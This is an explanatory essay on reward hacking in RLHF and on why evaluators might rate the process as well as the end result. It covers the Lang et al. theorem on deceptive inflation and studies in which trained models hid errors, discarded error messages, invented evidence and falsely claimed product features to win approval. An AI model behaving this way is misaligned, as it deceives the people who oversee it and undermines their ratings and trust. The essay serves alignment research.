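# Asking evaluators to judge the process and visible mistakes, and not only the final state of a task

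## A cleaning task, its evaluator and what each can see

Process feedback trains a person or a machine by rating the actions it takes. Rating only the result is more common, but a learner rated on how things look at the end can do well by hiding what went wrong. Scott Emmons, an AI safety researcher at UC Berkeley, gave Filan a household example in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024), an episode of the podcast AXRP. Emmons's parents wanted the house clean, but as a child he did not care about that and wanted to go out and play. A child in that position could sweep the debris under the sofa and leave.

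The parents are the evaluator, the party whose ratings shape later behaviour, and the child is the learner. The final state is the condition of the house when the child puts the broom away. It includes the debris under the sofa, though the parents see only what is in plain view. The process is the sequence of actions that led to that state. Parents who come home, glance round the room and say "well done" are giving end-result feedback, a rating based only on what they can see once the task is over. They would be giving process feedback if they had watched the sweeping and rated that.

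The true value of an episode is how good it is by the evaluator's own standards, and the parents' standards count hidden debris as a fault. The apparent value is how good the evaluator believes the episode to be. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024), the paper that Emmons co-wrote and was there to discuss, defines apparent value precisely. The evaluator assigns a probability to each course of events that might lie behind what it observes. The apparent value is the average of the true values of those possibilities, weighted by their probabilities.

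Suppose a properly clean house is worth 10 to the parents and a house with debris under the sofa is worth 4. They see a bare floor and think there is a 90% chance that the dirt went into the bin and a 10% chance that it went under the furniture. The apparent value is then 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4, even if the dirt is under the sofa and the true value is 4. A sibling who carried everything to the bin would also get 9.4, because the two floors look the same.

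Emmons says that none of these problems would arise if true and apparent value always agreed. The two can differ because the evaluator misreads the evidence or because the evidence is missing. Even an evaluator who reasons perfectly cannot give useful feedback about a room with no camera in it.

### How ratings train an AI system

AI companies train chatbots on ratings too. The method that made this standard is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where "reinforcement learning" means learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual recipe, which OpenAI established in 2022 with InstructGPT. It begins with a language model, a program that continues text, which has already been trained on examples of questions with good answers. People compare alternative answers to the same prompt and pick the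 better one. Engineers use a large collection of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a single number that roughly predicts how much people would like it. The last stage is a repeated cycle in which the language model writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's internal parameters so that it produces high-scoring text more often.

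Getting from choices to numbers takes an assumption about how people choose. Lang and colleagues use the standard one, in which the chance that someone prefers episode A to episode B depends on the difference in value:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(G(A) - G(B))}}$$

Here $G$ is the true value and $\beta$ measures how consistently the person picks the better option. With $\beta = 1$, an episode with a one-point advantage wins 73% of comparisons, and one with a two-point advantage wins 88%. Inverting the formula gives an estimate of the difference in value between two episodes from the share of comparisons each wins. When people see only part of an episode, their choices depend on its apparent value, which replaces $G$ in the formula. A reward model fitted to those choices therefore learns to measure apparent value.

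A language model can learn to give the evaluator too high an opinion of its work without wanting something, as the child in the story wanted to play, and without any picture of what the evaluator believes. If the model happens on such behaviour by trial and error and the rating goes up, training makes that behaviour more frequent. Emmons explains that the paper's definitions deliberately leave out the learner's mental processes.

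The evaluator can also be a program. Lambert describes a newer kind of training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks where a program can check the result, such as a sum with a known answer or code that has to pass tests. This removes human error from the rating, but the evaluator's view is still partial because tests cover only what their writers thought to test.

### Reward hacking and the office robot

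Reward hacking means earning a high rating by a route that the people who set the rating did not want. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a route the designer would not want "if they understood", so the definition also covers cases that nobody notices.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard illustration, which is also about cleaning. It imagines a robot that tidies an office. If the robot's reward depends on an absence of messes, it might switch off its vision or cover the messes with something it cannot see through. If it is rewarded for each mess it cleans, it might make new ones. If designers reward it for using bleach, because a cleaner office normally uses more, it might pour the bleach down the drain.

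Only some of these tricks hide anything. A robot that makes a mess and then mops it up can leave the office spotless, but anyone watching would see the problem at once. Covering the mess is more like the child's trick with the sofa, because it makes the office look cleaner without cleaning it. But the robot hides the mess from its own camera, which is used to compute its reward, while the child is fooling someone else.

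Amodei and colleagues discuss the case with a separate evaluator under the heading of scalable oversight. We might really want the robot's work to satisfy a user who had spent hours inspecting it. No one can inspect every training episode that thoroughly, so designers rely on quick checks, such as whether there is visible dirt on the floor. When a robot hides a mess under the rug, the quick check no longer predicts the thorough judgement. They suggested giving the thorough judgement on a small share of episodes and letting the robot learn when the quick check is a good guide to it. A robot trained that way would have reason to avoid hiding messes under the rug. This was a conjecture, which they proposed experiments to test, and it depends on the thorough inspection including a look under the rug.

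### The proposal and where it comes from

To remedy this, evaluators judge the learner's actions and any mistakes they can see, as well as the final state of the room. The training also gives the learner an incentive to reveal mistakes.

Neither half works well alone. If the parents only start taking off marks for every mistake they can see, a child who knocks over a plant loses marks for leaving the soil in view but can still hide it behind the sofa. The child therefore has to score better by saying "there is soil behind the sofa, and I may have scratched the floor" than by keeping quiet. A learner's report that it may have made a mistake is called a flag. Somebody also has to follow up on flags. If the parents never look behind the sofa, the soil stays there, and a child could get credit for confessing to things that never happened.

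These ideas developed over about ten years. In 2014 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described agents that take whichever action an overseer would rate most highly after long thought, in an essay now on Arbital as *Approval directed agents*. The example of the office robot that might cover a mess appeared in a June 2016 paper that Christiano co-wrote. Ought, the organisation behind the research assistant Elicit, published *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* in 2022. It supplied the slogan and gave most of the credit for anything new in it to Christiano and Jonathan Uesato of DeepMind. In February 2024 Lang and colleagues proved that a learner that maximises apparent value but falls short on true value must be inflating the evaluator's opinion, sacrificing true value to impress the evaluator, or both. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *CAST*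 in June 2024. It concerns corrigibility, roughly an AI's disposition to help its overseers find and fix its flaws, and includes stories about an assistant that volunteers its possible mistakes. Harms has since reported that the attempt to define corrigibility mathematically failed, and in November 2025 published a list of serious flaws in the work.

Ought also favored judging the process because sometimes there is no final state to look at, or it arrives too late to be useful. For example, a forecast of a vaccine's effects over several decades can't be checked against the outcome until those decades have passed. People trust some work before they see the result because they can follow the reasoning behind it. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly because the deployment followed a plan they understood. This reason for judging the process applies even if the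 learner is perfectly honest and hides no debris.

### Seeing, asking and crediting

The phrase "process-based" has caused a lot of confusion. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision" / MONA*, reports needing many hours and a 7,000-word comment thread to work out what one advocate, Holden Karnofsky, meant by it. Much of the confusion comes from failing to distinguish three things that can vary independently: what the evaluator sees, what question the evaluator answers, and which of the learner's actions get credit for the rating.

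The parents might see only the living-room floor, or they might also look under the sofa, or have a camera running all afternoon. Looking under the sofa gives them a better view of the final state, which would defeat this particular trick, but it tells them nothing about the process. Emmons's practical advice is partly to improve what evaluators can see, by building better sensors and tools so that a person rating an AI agent can find out what it actually did on the computer or the internet. Developers have to spend time building the tools and evaluators have to spend time using them, and Emmons thinks one could measure whether the extra information is worth that time. So the case for watching the process is weak wherever a thorough inspection at the end takes little effort. It is stronger where the traces disappear, or where the learner knows more hiding places than the evaluator does.

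An evaluator who can see everything may still judge only whether the result is right. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared judging the result with judging the process. Their language model solved grade-school math problems by writing out its working line by line, down to a final number. One kind of rating checked only that number against the answer key. For the other, people read the working next to a reference solution and marked the first step with a major mistake, if they found one. A major mistake was a false statement, or a step that someone would have to undo to reach the right answer. Every step before the mark counted as correct, and every step from the mark onwards as incorrect.

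The two ratings of the same written solution can differ, because wrong steps sometimes lead to the right number. This matters if a pupil has to learn from the working. Judging the steps also takes far more work than judging the final answer. A computer can check the answer by comparing two whole numbers, but Uesato and colleagues had to recruit people who could follow the mathematics to check the steps. They discarded about a fifth of the resulting data because some annotators didn't agree with the others often enough or because the problems were ambiguous. That left 1,560 labelled solutions for training, with 9,856 steps in total.

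Credit is the least obvious of the three. Suppose the parents rate the cleaning room by room, and the child begins in the hall by turning down the lights for the whole house. The parents dislike this and take off a point. But the dirt in the next four rooms is now harder to see, so each of those ratings is a point higher than it would have been. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward and the rewards that come after it. Turning down the lights therefore gets 4 − 1 = 3 points, and the child learns to do it. If each action got credit only for its own rating, turning down the lights would get −1, even though the parents saw the same things and answered the same question. Rating every step therefore doesn't guarantee that the child won't learn a plan that spans several steps. Farquhar and colleagues produced such plans with step-by-step rewards in all three of their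 test settings.

These distinctions make Byrnes's difficulty easy to understand. Ought wanted people to be able to follow each piece of the reasoning, which is largely a demand about the view. Karnofsky's version is mostly about credit. An AI system may brainstorm unobserved for five hours, so long as it has no contact with the outside world meanwhile. It then proposes a step, such as sending an email. In a small share of cases, an evaluator judges the proposal before anyone carries it out, and that judgement adjusts only what the system did since its previous step. Someone who takes "process-based" to mean that an evaluator watches the learner work will expect transparency that this arrangement does not provide.

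## How rating the end result rewards hiding a mistake

Suppose a cleaning robot has to get a stain out of a rug. Scrubbing works 60% of the time, and a clean rug is worth 10 to the evaluator. When scrubbing fails, the stain stays visible and the rug is worth 2. The robot can also turn the rug so that the stain is under the sofa. The rug is then worth 0, because nobody knows that the stain still needs treatment. The evaluator sees only the finished room, which looks the same whether the rug is clean or the stain is hidden.

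The evaluator suspects that 10% of clean-looking rooms hide a stain, so a clean-looking room has an apparent value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. A visible stain leaves nothing to guess at, and its apparent value is its true value, 2. The robot has three plans to choose from:

| Plan | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Scrub and leave the result in view | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 | 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.2 |
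| Cover the stain at once | 0 | 9 |
| Scrub, then cover the stain if scrubbing fails | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 | 9 |

Scrubbing and leaving the result in view is best for the evaluator but gets the lowest rating. The other two plans tie, so the ratings give the robot no reason to scrub. If scrubbing used time or power that counted against the robot, its best plan would be to cover every stain straight away.

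Training from comparisons also rewards hiding the mistake. Under the choice formula with β = 1, an evaluator who compares two finished rooms prefers the one with the covered stain 99.9% of the time, because it scores 9 and the room with the visible stain scores 2. If the evaluator could see under the sofa, they would prefer the room with the visible stain 88% of the time.

### Overestimates and underestimates

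Lang and colleagues worked out the general case. Write $s$ for everything that happens in an episode, $O(s)$ for what the evaluator sees of it, and $B(s' \mid O(s))$ for the probability that the evaluator then gives to any possible course of events $s'$. In these symbols, the apparent value is

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

Most tasks involve chance, so the same learner produces different episodes. $J$ is the average true value of a learner's episodes, and $J_{\text{obs}}$ is their average apparent value. Lang and colleagues prove that ordinary RLHF, given unlimited comparisons, favours whichever learner has the highest $J_{\text{obs}}$. This happens because the standard algorithm assumes that the evaluator saw everything.

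An evaluator can err in two directions. The overestimation error $E^+$ is the amount by which a rating is too high, and the underestimation error $E^-$ is the amount by which it is too low:

$$E^+(s) = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)) \qquad E^-(s) = \max(0,\; G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s))$$

If a rating is three points too high, $E^+$ is 3 and $E^-$ is 0. If it is three points too low, $E^+$ is 0 and $E^-$ is 3. Either way, $E^+ - E^-$ equals the apparent value minus the true value. The same holds for the averages over all of a learner's episodes, which carry a bar:

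$$\bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^- = J_{\text{obs}} - J$$

The paper's main theorem follows in a few lines. Take a learner $\pi$ that is the best possible for appearances but not truly the best, and a learner $\pi^*$ that is truly the best but not the best for appearances. Then $\pi$ has the higher apparent value and the lower true value, so the gap $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ is larger for $\pi$ than for $\pi^*$. Replacing each gap by $\bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-$ and rearranging gives

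$$\left[\bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^+(\pi^*)\right] + \left[\bar{E}^-(\pi^*) - \bar{E}^-(\pi)\right] > 0$$

If two numbers add up to more than zero, at least one of them is positive. If the left bracket is positive, the evaluator overestimates $\pi$ by more than $\pi^*$, and $\pi$ has the better rating, which is called deceptive inflation. If the right bracket is positive, the evaluator underestimates $\pi$ by less than $\pi^*$, but $\pi$ does less good. This is called overjustification, because the learner gives up true value to make good work noticed. Both can happen at once.

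The two brackets sum to the apparent value gained plus the true value lost. Compared with the honest robot, a robot that covers its failures gains 9 − 6.2 = 2.8 points of apparent value and loses 6.8 − 6 = 0.8 points of true value, for a total of 3.6. All of this is extra overestimation, because in 40% of episodes the evaluator gives a 9 to a room worth 0. The underestimation error is 0.6 for both robots, because each gets the rug clean 60% of the time and the wary evaluator gives a clean rug 9 instead of 10.

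A robot that covers every stain at once meets both definitions. Its underestimation error is zero, because it produces no clean rugs for the evaluator to underrate, and its true value is far below the honest robot's. This formally counts as overjustification even though the robot hasn't shown anyone any good work, so the term is broader than its name suggests.

### What the theorem assumes

The proof is little more than subtraction, so its relevance depends largely on whether the set-up resembles real training. Lang and colleagues assume that there is one evaluator with fixed values, that the learner can see everything, and that a given state of the world always looks the same to the evaluator. They also assume that the evaluator chooses between episodes according to the formula above. They know that real people don't choose this way, but they regard the assumption as optimistic and expect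 the problems in practice to be at least as bad. The evaluator's beliefs do not have to be sensible. The model omits learners that talk, such as a robot that announces "the rug is clean", because what the evaluator sees depends only on the state of the world.

Real training stops short of the best possible rating, but the inequality can still apply, because it holds for any two learners when one has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the other. This includes a half-trained robot that has just begun to hide its failures. Emmons told Filan that he and his co-authors had not yet analysed how training reaches its end point, or how to set it up so that a learner that stops short turns out as well as possible.

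The problem goes beyond RLHF. Lang and colleagues extend the result to direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. Emmons suspects that the same trade-off appears in any process that maximises how good people believe the world is. The proof supports him, since the subtraction doesn't involve comparisons. A householder who tries ten robots and keeps the one that leaves the cleanest-looking rooms may well pick one that covers stains, even if nobody trained the robots on ratings.

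Lang and colleagues call the robot's behaviour deceptive, even though the robot needn't intend to deceive or know that anyone holds beliefs about rugs. They use a definition of deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. The rise in overestimation represents the false beliefs, and the better rating is what the robot pursues instead of the truth.

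Filan questioned whether a learner should count as deceptive just because the evaluator reasons badly. Emmons imagined a robot that innocently opens a refrigerator door in front of someone who concludes that it has cleaned the whole house. He replied that training wouldn't particularly encourage a one-off misunderstanding, but if opening the door reliably earned a thumbs-up, RLHF would teach the robot to open it. The theorem still holds if readers reserve "deception" for deliberate acts and call this behavior something else.

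The theorem compares one learner with another, so it also doesn't imply that a learner is good when its rating is accurate or too low. In one of the paper's small examples, the best option looks the same as a disastrous one and so gets a poor rating, and training settles on a mediocre option that is better than it looks. Another example shows that the incentive to hide extends to bad luck as well as mistakes. An episode sometimes begins in a bad state through no fault of the learner, and the learner then gives up some true value to reach a point where the evaluator can't tell how the episode began.

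### Why suspicion is not enough

The evaluator could trust clean-looking rooms less. If the evaluator suspects that a share $q$ of them hide a stain, a clean-looking room gets $10(1-q)$ points. A room with a visible stain gets 2 points, so covering a failed scrub earns a higher rating until $q$ reaches 80%.

Even an evaluator who knows exactly how often robots hide stains can end up rewarding them for it. Suppose that every robot scrubs and then covers its failures. All the rooms look clean and 40% of them hide a stain, so an evaluator with accurate beliefs gives each room a 6, which is what these robots are worth on average. But a robot that leaves its failures in view would now get 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 2 = 4.4, even though its true value is 6.8. The honest robot loses points on the rugs it really did clean, because the evaluator can't tell them from covered stains by looking at the finished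 room.

Honesty isn't stable either. If every robot left its failures in view, evaluators would have no reason to suspect a clean-looking room and would rate it 10. The first robot to cover its failures would then get 10 while the others got 6.8.

Accurate beliefs would be enough for an evaluator who knows exactly how each learner behaves and reasons perfectly about it. Lang and colleagues prove that $J_{\text{obs}}$ equals $J$ in this case. Such an evaluator wouldn't need to look at the room. They would give the honest robot's clean-looking rooms a 10 and the hiding robot's a 6, and the honest robot would win by 6.8 to 6. This requires a separate belief about each robot. An evaluator who sees only finished rooms, and doesn't know which habits produced them, has to be equally suspicious of all of them. Lang and colleagues call the fully informed evaluator unrealistic. The learner's behaviour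 also keeps changing during training, so what the evaluator knew about it may no longer be true.

Too much suspicion discourages the robot from removing stains as well as from covering them. At 85%, a clean-looking room rates 1.5, while a room with a visible stain rates 2. Honest scrubbing gets an average of 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.7, which is less than the 2 a robot gets if it never touches the rug.

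The robot covers stains if clean-looking rooms rate higher than rooms with visible stains, and leaves the rug alone if they rate lower. If the two rate the same, it has no reason to prefer either action. Lang and colleagues prove this with an abstract example that has the same structure. A good action and a bad one lead to outcomes that look alike, but the good action occasionally fails visibly. However the evaluator chooses between the outcomes they see, the good action does not win. The evaluator has to see something different, such as some of the scrubbing.

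In other tasks, the right amount of suspicion can help. Emmons described to Filan a kind of game in which the evaluator settles on a way of forming beliefs, and training then produces the learner that does best against it. The learner hides things if the evaluator is too trusting, and spends its time proving its innocence if the evaluator is too suspicious. Filan pointed out that an evaluator who also wants to be right has to find a level of suspicion that fits the learner it produces, which is hard.

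### Hidden errors in a software log

In the paper's two main examples, an AI agent installs software by typing commands, and the evaluator reads a log of the output. In one of them, the agent installs the drivers for a graphics card, which is worth 1 point, and can then try to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on the card. Success adds 10 points and failure takes away 5. The agent can add a few characters to its command to discard any error message, and hiding a failure this way lowers the outcome's value to the evaluator by a further $r$ points. If the log mentions only the drivers, the agent may have stopped there, or it may have tried to install CUDA, failed and discarded the error.

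If the evaluator gives probability $p_H$ to the hidden failure, that log has an apparent value of $1 - p_H(5 + r)$. An openly reported failure comes to 1 − 5 = −4. Hiding a failure therefore pays whenever

$$p_H < \frac{5}{5 + r}$$

With $r = 1$ the threshold is 83%, close to the figure for the rug. It falls to 50% if the evaluator dislikes hidden failures enough to set $r$ at 5.

Suspicion can fix this only if CUDA has more than a one-in-three chance of installing successfully. The agent should then attempt the installation and log the result, and it will if the evaluator is suspicious enough. If the chance is lower, the agent should stop after the drivers, but no level of suspicion makes it do so. Stopping always leaves the ambiguous log. Attempting the installation and discarding the errors leaves the same log if it fails but a visible success if it works, so its apparent value is always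 higher than that of stopping.

If the evaluator is very suspicious, the agent makes the unwise attempt openly. Suppose the attempt has a 10% chance of success, $r = 1$ and the evaluator's suspicion is 90%. Stopping after installing the drivers is worth 1, but the evaluator values it at −4.4 because it looks like a cover-up. An open attempt is worth −2.5 on average, and the evaluator values it correctly. Training therefore selects the open attempt even though stopping is better, which is a case of overjustification.

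In the other example, the agent installs Python and then, optionally, the numerical library NumPy. The ordinary NumPy command prints nothing when it succeeds, so a silent log could mean that the installation worked or that the agent skipped it. A "verbose" setting prints a confirmation, along with clutter that the evaluator would rather not read. With a 50% chance of success and a 1-point penalty for clutter, the agent gets its best rating by skipping NumPy if the evaluator thinks it more than 30% likely that a silent log means success. Below 30%, it gets its best rating by using the verbose setting. Training never selects the ordinary quiet installation, even though it is actually the best choice.

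Lang and colleagues checked these thresholds in simulations with an artificial evaluator. In the CUDA example, the agent's behaviour switched exactly at the calculated thresholds. The same was true in the NumPy example except in four cases, where the agent used the verbose setting when it should have skipped the installation. The simulations have only a handful of states, so they confirm the calculations but don't show how often a large model would behave like this.

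### Correcting for what the evaluator believed

If standard RLHF goes wrong by assuming that the evaluator saw everything, designers could instead accurately model what the evaluator believes. Emmons gave Filan the example of a faulty screen that swaps red and blue. An evaluator who likes red will keep choosing things that look red on the screen but are really blue. Standard RLHF learns that they prefer blue, but anyone who knows about the screen can reverse the answers and recover the right preference.

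The rug is harder. Suppose the designers know that the evaluator suspects a hidden stain in 10% of clean-looking rooms, and want to work out what a clean rug ($x$) and a covered stain ($y$) are really worth. The rating of 9 tells them that

$$0.9x + 0.1y = 9$$

The true answer, $x = 10$ and $y = 0$, fits the equation, but so does $x = 8$ and $y = 18$. Designers who settled on the second pair would train the robot to cover stains. Rating more rooms wouldn't show which pair is right, because every rating would produce the same equation.

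Lang and colleagues call what remains open the ambiguity. In general, the evaluator's choices can't distinguish the true values $G$ from altered values $G + G'$ if the alteration averages out to zero under every belief that the evaluator might form:

$$\sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o)\, G'(s') = 0 \quad \text{for every observation } o$$

Designers can rule out some alterations if they know that the value of an episode is the sum of the values of the states it passes through. Whatever alterations survive both conditions make up the ambiguity, and no amount of data removes it. (There is also an unknown constant added to every episode, but it doesn't affect which behaviour is best.)

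The ambiguity can disappear if the evaluator's suspicion varies. The evaluator might trust clean-looking rooms less when the light is poor, suspect 30% of them, and rate them 7. That gives a second equation, $0.7x + 0.3y = 7$, and the only solution to both equations is $x = 10$ and $y = 0$. The evaluator still can't see under the sofa in either kind of room, but the designers can separate the two values because the evaluator mixed them in different proportions and the designers know those proportions.

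To test belief modelling, Lang and colleagues trained agents on the CUDA and NumPy tasks, with and without a correct model of the evaluator's beliefs:

| Task and chance of success | Evaluator's belief about a log that stops after the first step | Truly best action | Standard training | Belief-aware training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% likely to hide a failure | Try it openly | Hides errors | Hides errors |
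| CUDA, 10% | 90% likely to hide a failure | Stop after the drivers | Tries it openly | Stops after the drivers |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% likely to mean success | Install quietly | Skips NumPy | Installs quietly |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% likely to mean success | Install quietly | Uses the verbose setting | Installs quietly |

Standard training failed all four times, and belief-aware training succeeded three times. The theory explains only the two NumPy successes. In those cases, the designers can learn the value of installing Python and stopping from the unambiguous logs. They can then subtract that part from the rating of a silent log and use the remainder to find the value of a quiet success.

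In the CUDA task, the ratings can't establish whether discarding errors is good or bad. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the command would have discarded errors, so the ratings determine only the average value of those two successes. They are therefore consistent with a set of values in which discarding errors is very good. Belief-aware training still found the right behaviour when CUDA had a 10% chance of success, which Lang and colleagues attribute to luck.

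Belief modelling can even make things worse. Lang and colleagues describe a choice between two equally good options that look alike and a better third option that looks different. Standard training gets this right, since confusing two equally good options does no harm. Belief-aware training might instead greatly overvalue one lookalike and greatly undervalue the other, and those values would fit the evaluator's choices just as well. The learner would then pick the overvalued option. Designers would need a cautious rule for choosing among the values that fit, which Lang and colleagues leave to future work.

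Designers also have to know the evaluator's beliefs, and they can know them only roughly. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors about the beliefs cause only small errors in the values, but how small depends on the case. Suppose the designers think the evaluator's suspicion in poor light is 31% when it is really 30%. They will calculate that a covered stain is worth 0.4 instead of 0, which is harmless. Now suppose the light hardly affects the evaluator's suspicion, which is 10% in good light and 12% in poor light, and the designers take the 12% for 13%. They will calculate that a covered stain is worth 3, which is more than a visible stain is worth, and they will train the robot to hide its failures.

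No one forms probabilities over complete sequences of events. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) more plausibly assume that people judge work by a limited number of features. Each piece of work has every feature to some degree. Its value is the sum of those degrees, each multiplied by what the feature is worth to the evaluator. The rating is the same sum, but uses the degrees the evaluator believes are there. The ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs are varied enough that, for every possible piece of work, some combination of them matches its true features.

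One of Lang and Forré's examples concerns computer code with four features: security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. An evaluator rates four blocks of code and believes that none has a vulnerability, although one does. The ratings therefore contain no information about how bad vulnerabilities are, and even a set of values that rewards vulnerabilities would fit them. Lang and Forré then add a block whose only features are that it is valid and has a vulnerability, which the evaluator spots. Comparing its rating with that of a block the evaluator believed to be only valid shows how much the evaluator marks code down for a vulnerability.

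This is encouraging because catching that type of mistake once is enough, even though the evaluator still misses the vulnerability in the earlier block. But the designers have to know that the evaluator missed it. Otherwise, they would take the faulty block's good rating as evidence that the evaluator doesn't mind vulnerabilities.

Nobody has a list of the features an evaluator uses, but Lang and Forré show that designers could do without an exact one. They could use a different set of features, as long as it can reproduce every combination of true values and ratings that the evaluator's own features allow. This more flexible set leaves at least as much ambiguity as the evaluator's own, but if it leaves none, it yields the correct values.

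Lang and Forré suggest looking for such a set inside a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data. Some research has found that simple combinations of a language model's internal signals correspond to concepts people recognise. The paper is purely theoretical, and the suggestion is preliminary. The suggestion also moves part of the difficulty into the foundation model, which would need internal signals that distinguish a covered stain from a clean rug, and a vulnerability the evaluator noticed from one they missed.

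Emmons proposed an easier experiment to Filan. A language model can already predict what a person would believe after seeing a log with the error messages removed. Developers could add that prediction to the episode's record before fitting the reward model, and see whether the results improve.

Another option is to let the learner ask questions. A robot might stop and ask whether the evaluator would rather have a visible stain or a covered one, which the finished rooms alone don't reveal. But this works only if the training method uses the answer to work out what the evaluator values. Filan suggested that under ordinary RLHF the robot could ask, ignore the reply and do whatever looks best at the end. Emmons agreed that the standard method has no real mechanism for applying the answer to the rest of the robot's behaviour.

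## What trained systems did when rated on apparent results

Lang and colleagues' theorem identifies an incentive to mislead the evaluator, but a system might never learn to exploit it in real training. An experimenter who wants to show that end-result feedback causes a learner to mislead its evaluator has to train the same learner twice on the same task and change only how it is rated. Few studies do this, and most only observe a system that misled somebody, with no second system for comparison.

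Two kinds of failure can look the same to an evaluator. In one, the learner has evidence of its mistake but presents the work as sound. In the other, it never detects the error and wins approval because the wrong answer is persuasive. Both get the same rating, but a learner can only admit mistakes that it has some way of noticing.

### The robot hand

The oldest well-known case comes from a forerunner of today's RLHF. *Learning from human preferences* (OpenAI, 2017) describes how OpenAI and DeepMind's safety team trained simulated robots by showing a person two short video clips and asking which came closer to the goal. As training went on, the system selected the pairs of clips about which it was most uncertain. A simulated figure learned to backflip from about 900 of these choices, which took the person less than an hour to make.

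When the task was to grasp an object, the robot hand learned to move into the camera's line of sight, in front of the object, where it looked as if it had taken hold without having done so. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier for the evaluators to judge depth.

The evaluators in this case were already watching the hand move, but they couldn't judge depth. The case therefore supports giving evaluators a better view more than judging actions over results. The evidence is also weak, because OpenAI gives no figures for how often the hand did this.

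### Wrong answers that became more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test with human evaluators. They chose tasks with known correct answers so they could measure true and apparent value separately.

In the reading task, a language model received a long passage and a question with two possible answers, then chose an answer and argued for it. Thirty-five evaluators, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students, had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could write and run their own tests. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct judgements.

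Asking people to rate every training episode would have cost too much, so Wen and colleagues used automatic substitutes. For the reading task, they trained one model against a reward model built from people's untimed judgements of similar arguments, and another against a reward model built from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two chatbots. In the programming task, a program earned full marks if it passed the problem's two simplest tests. This measure was crude but realistic. Evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and the measure agreed with a human evaluator almost as often as two evaluators agreed with each other.

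| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers approved, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, unhurried judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

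Accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase means its wrong answers had become more convincing. In the first row, evaluators choosing between two answers were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

The evaluators kept trying. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

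The reading model invented evidence even before this training, but some of it was nonsensical, and the model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After the training, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was plausible. In one case it made up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

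The programs became harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on tests. Incorrect programs passed all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, although those tests had not appeared in training. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the problem's full set of tests. The earlier model's program passed 58.3%, but its clear layout made the mistake easy for an evaluator to find.

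Wen and colleagues also trained a version on whether its answers were actually correct. It became more accurate, and when it was wrong it misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed rating caused the problem, since the same kind of training with an accurate rating did much less harm. But no version was trained on judgements of how it reached its answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether process feedback would work better than a thorough check of the result.

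It also doesn't show that the models had noticed their own errors. Wen and colleagues used a probe, a small program that detects a particular signal in a model's internal activity. A similar probe had almost perfectly detected flawed code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it. On the model trained with RLHF, the probe did little better than guessing. This result is consistent with the model not registering its mistakes, but the probe could also have been measuring the wrong signal.

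### Asking for the rating later

When a shopper rates a chatbot's advice at the end of a conversation, before their new television arrives, they are partly rating what they expect of the television, and the chatbot helped form that expectation. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings given at this point with ratings given after the shopper had learned more about the outcome.

Their chatbot advised simulated shoppers who were choosing among three products. Only the chatbot could see a table of each product's features, so the shoppers had to ask about them. Shoppers who bought nothing scored 0, and those who bought a product without the feature they needed scored −1. If the product had the feature, the score was the price of the cheapest product with that feature divided by the price they paid, so paying $1,250 when the cheapest cost $1,000 scored 0.8. A larger language model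 played the shoppers and supplied the ratings.

When the evaluator rated the chatbot immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the shoppers' true scores fell below zero. When the evaluator learned the outcome before rating, both rose. In one example, the shopper wanted 8K resolution, which none of the three televisions had. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two did, while the one trained on later ratings correctly said that none did.

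In a simplified version of their mathematics, $m$ is what the chatbot tells the shopper and $s$ is a possible set of facts about the product. $U(s,m)$ is the shopper's score if those are the facts and the shopper acts on the advice. The two ratings are then

$$R_{\text{now}} = \sum_s b(s \mid m)\,U(s,m) \qquad R_{\text{later}} = \sum_s p(s)\,U(s,m)$$

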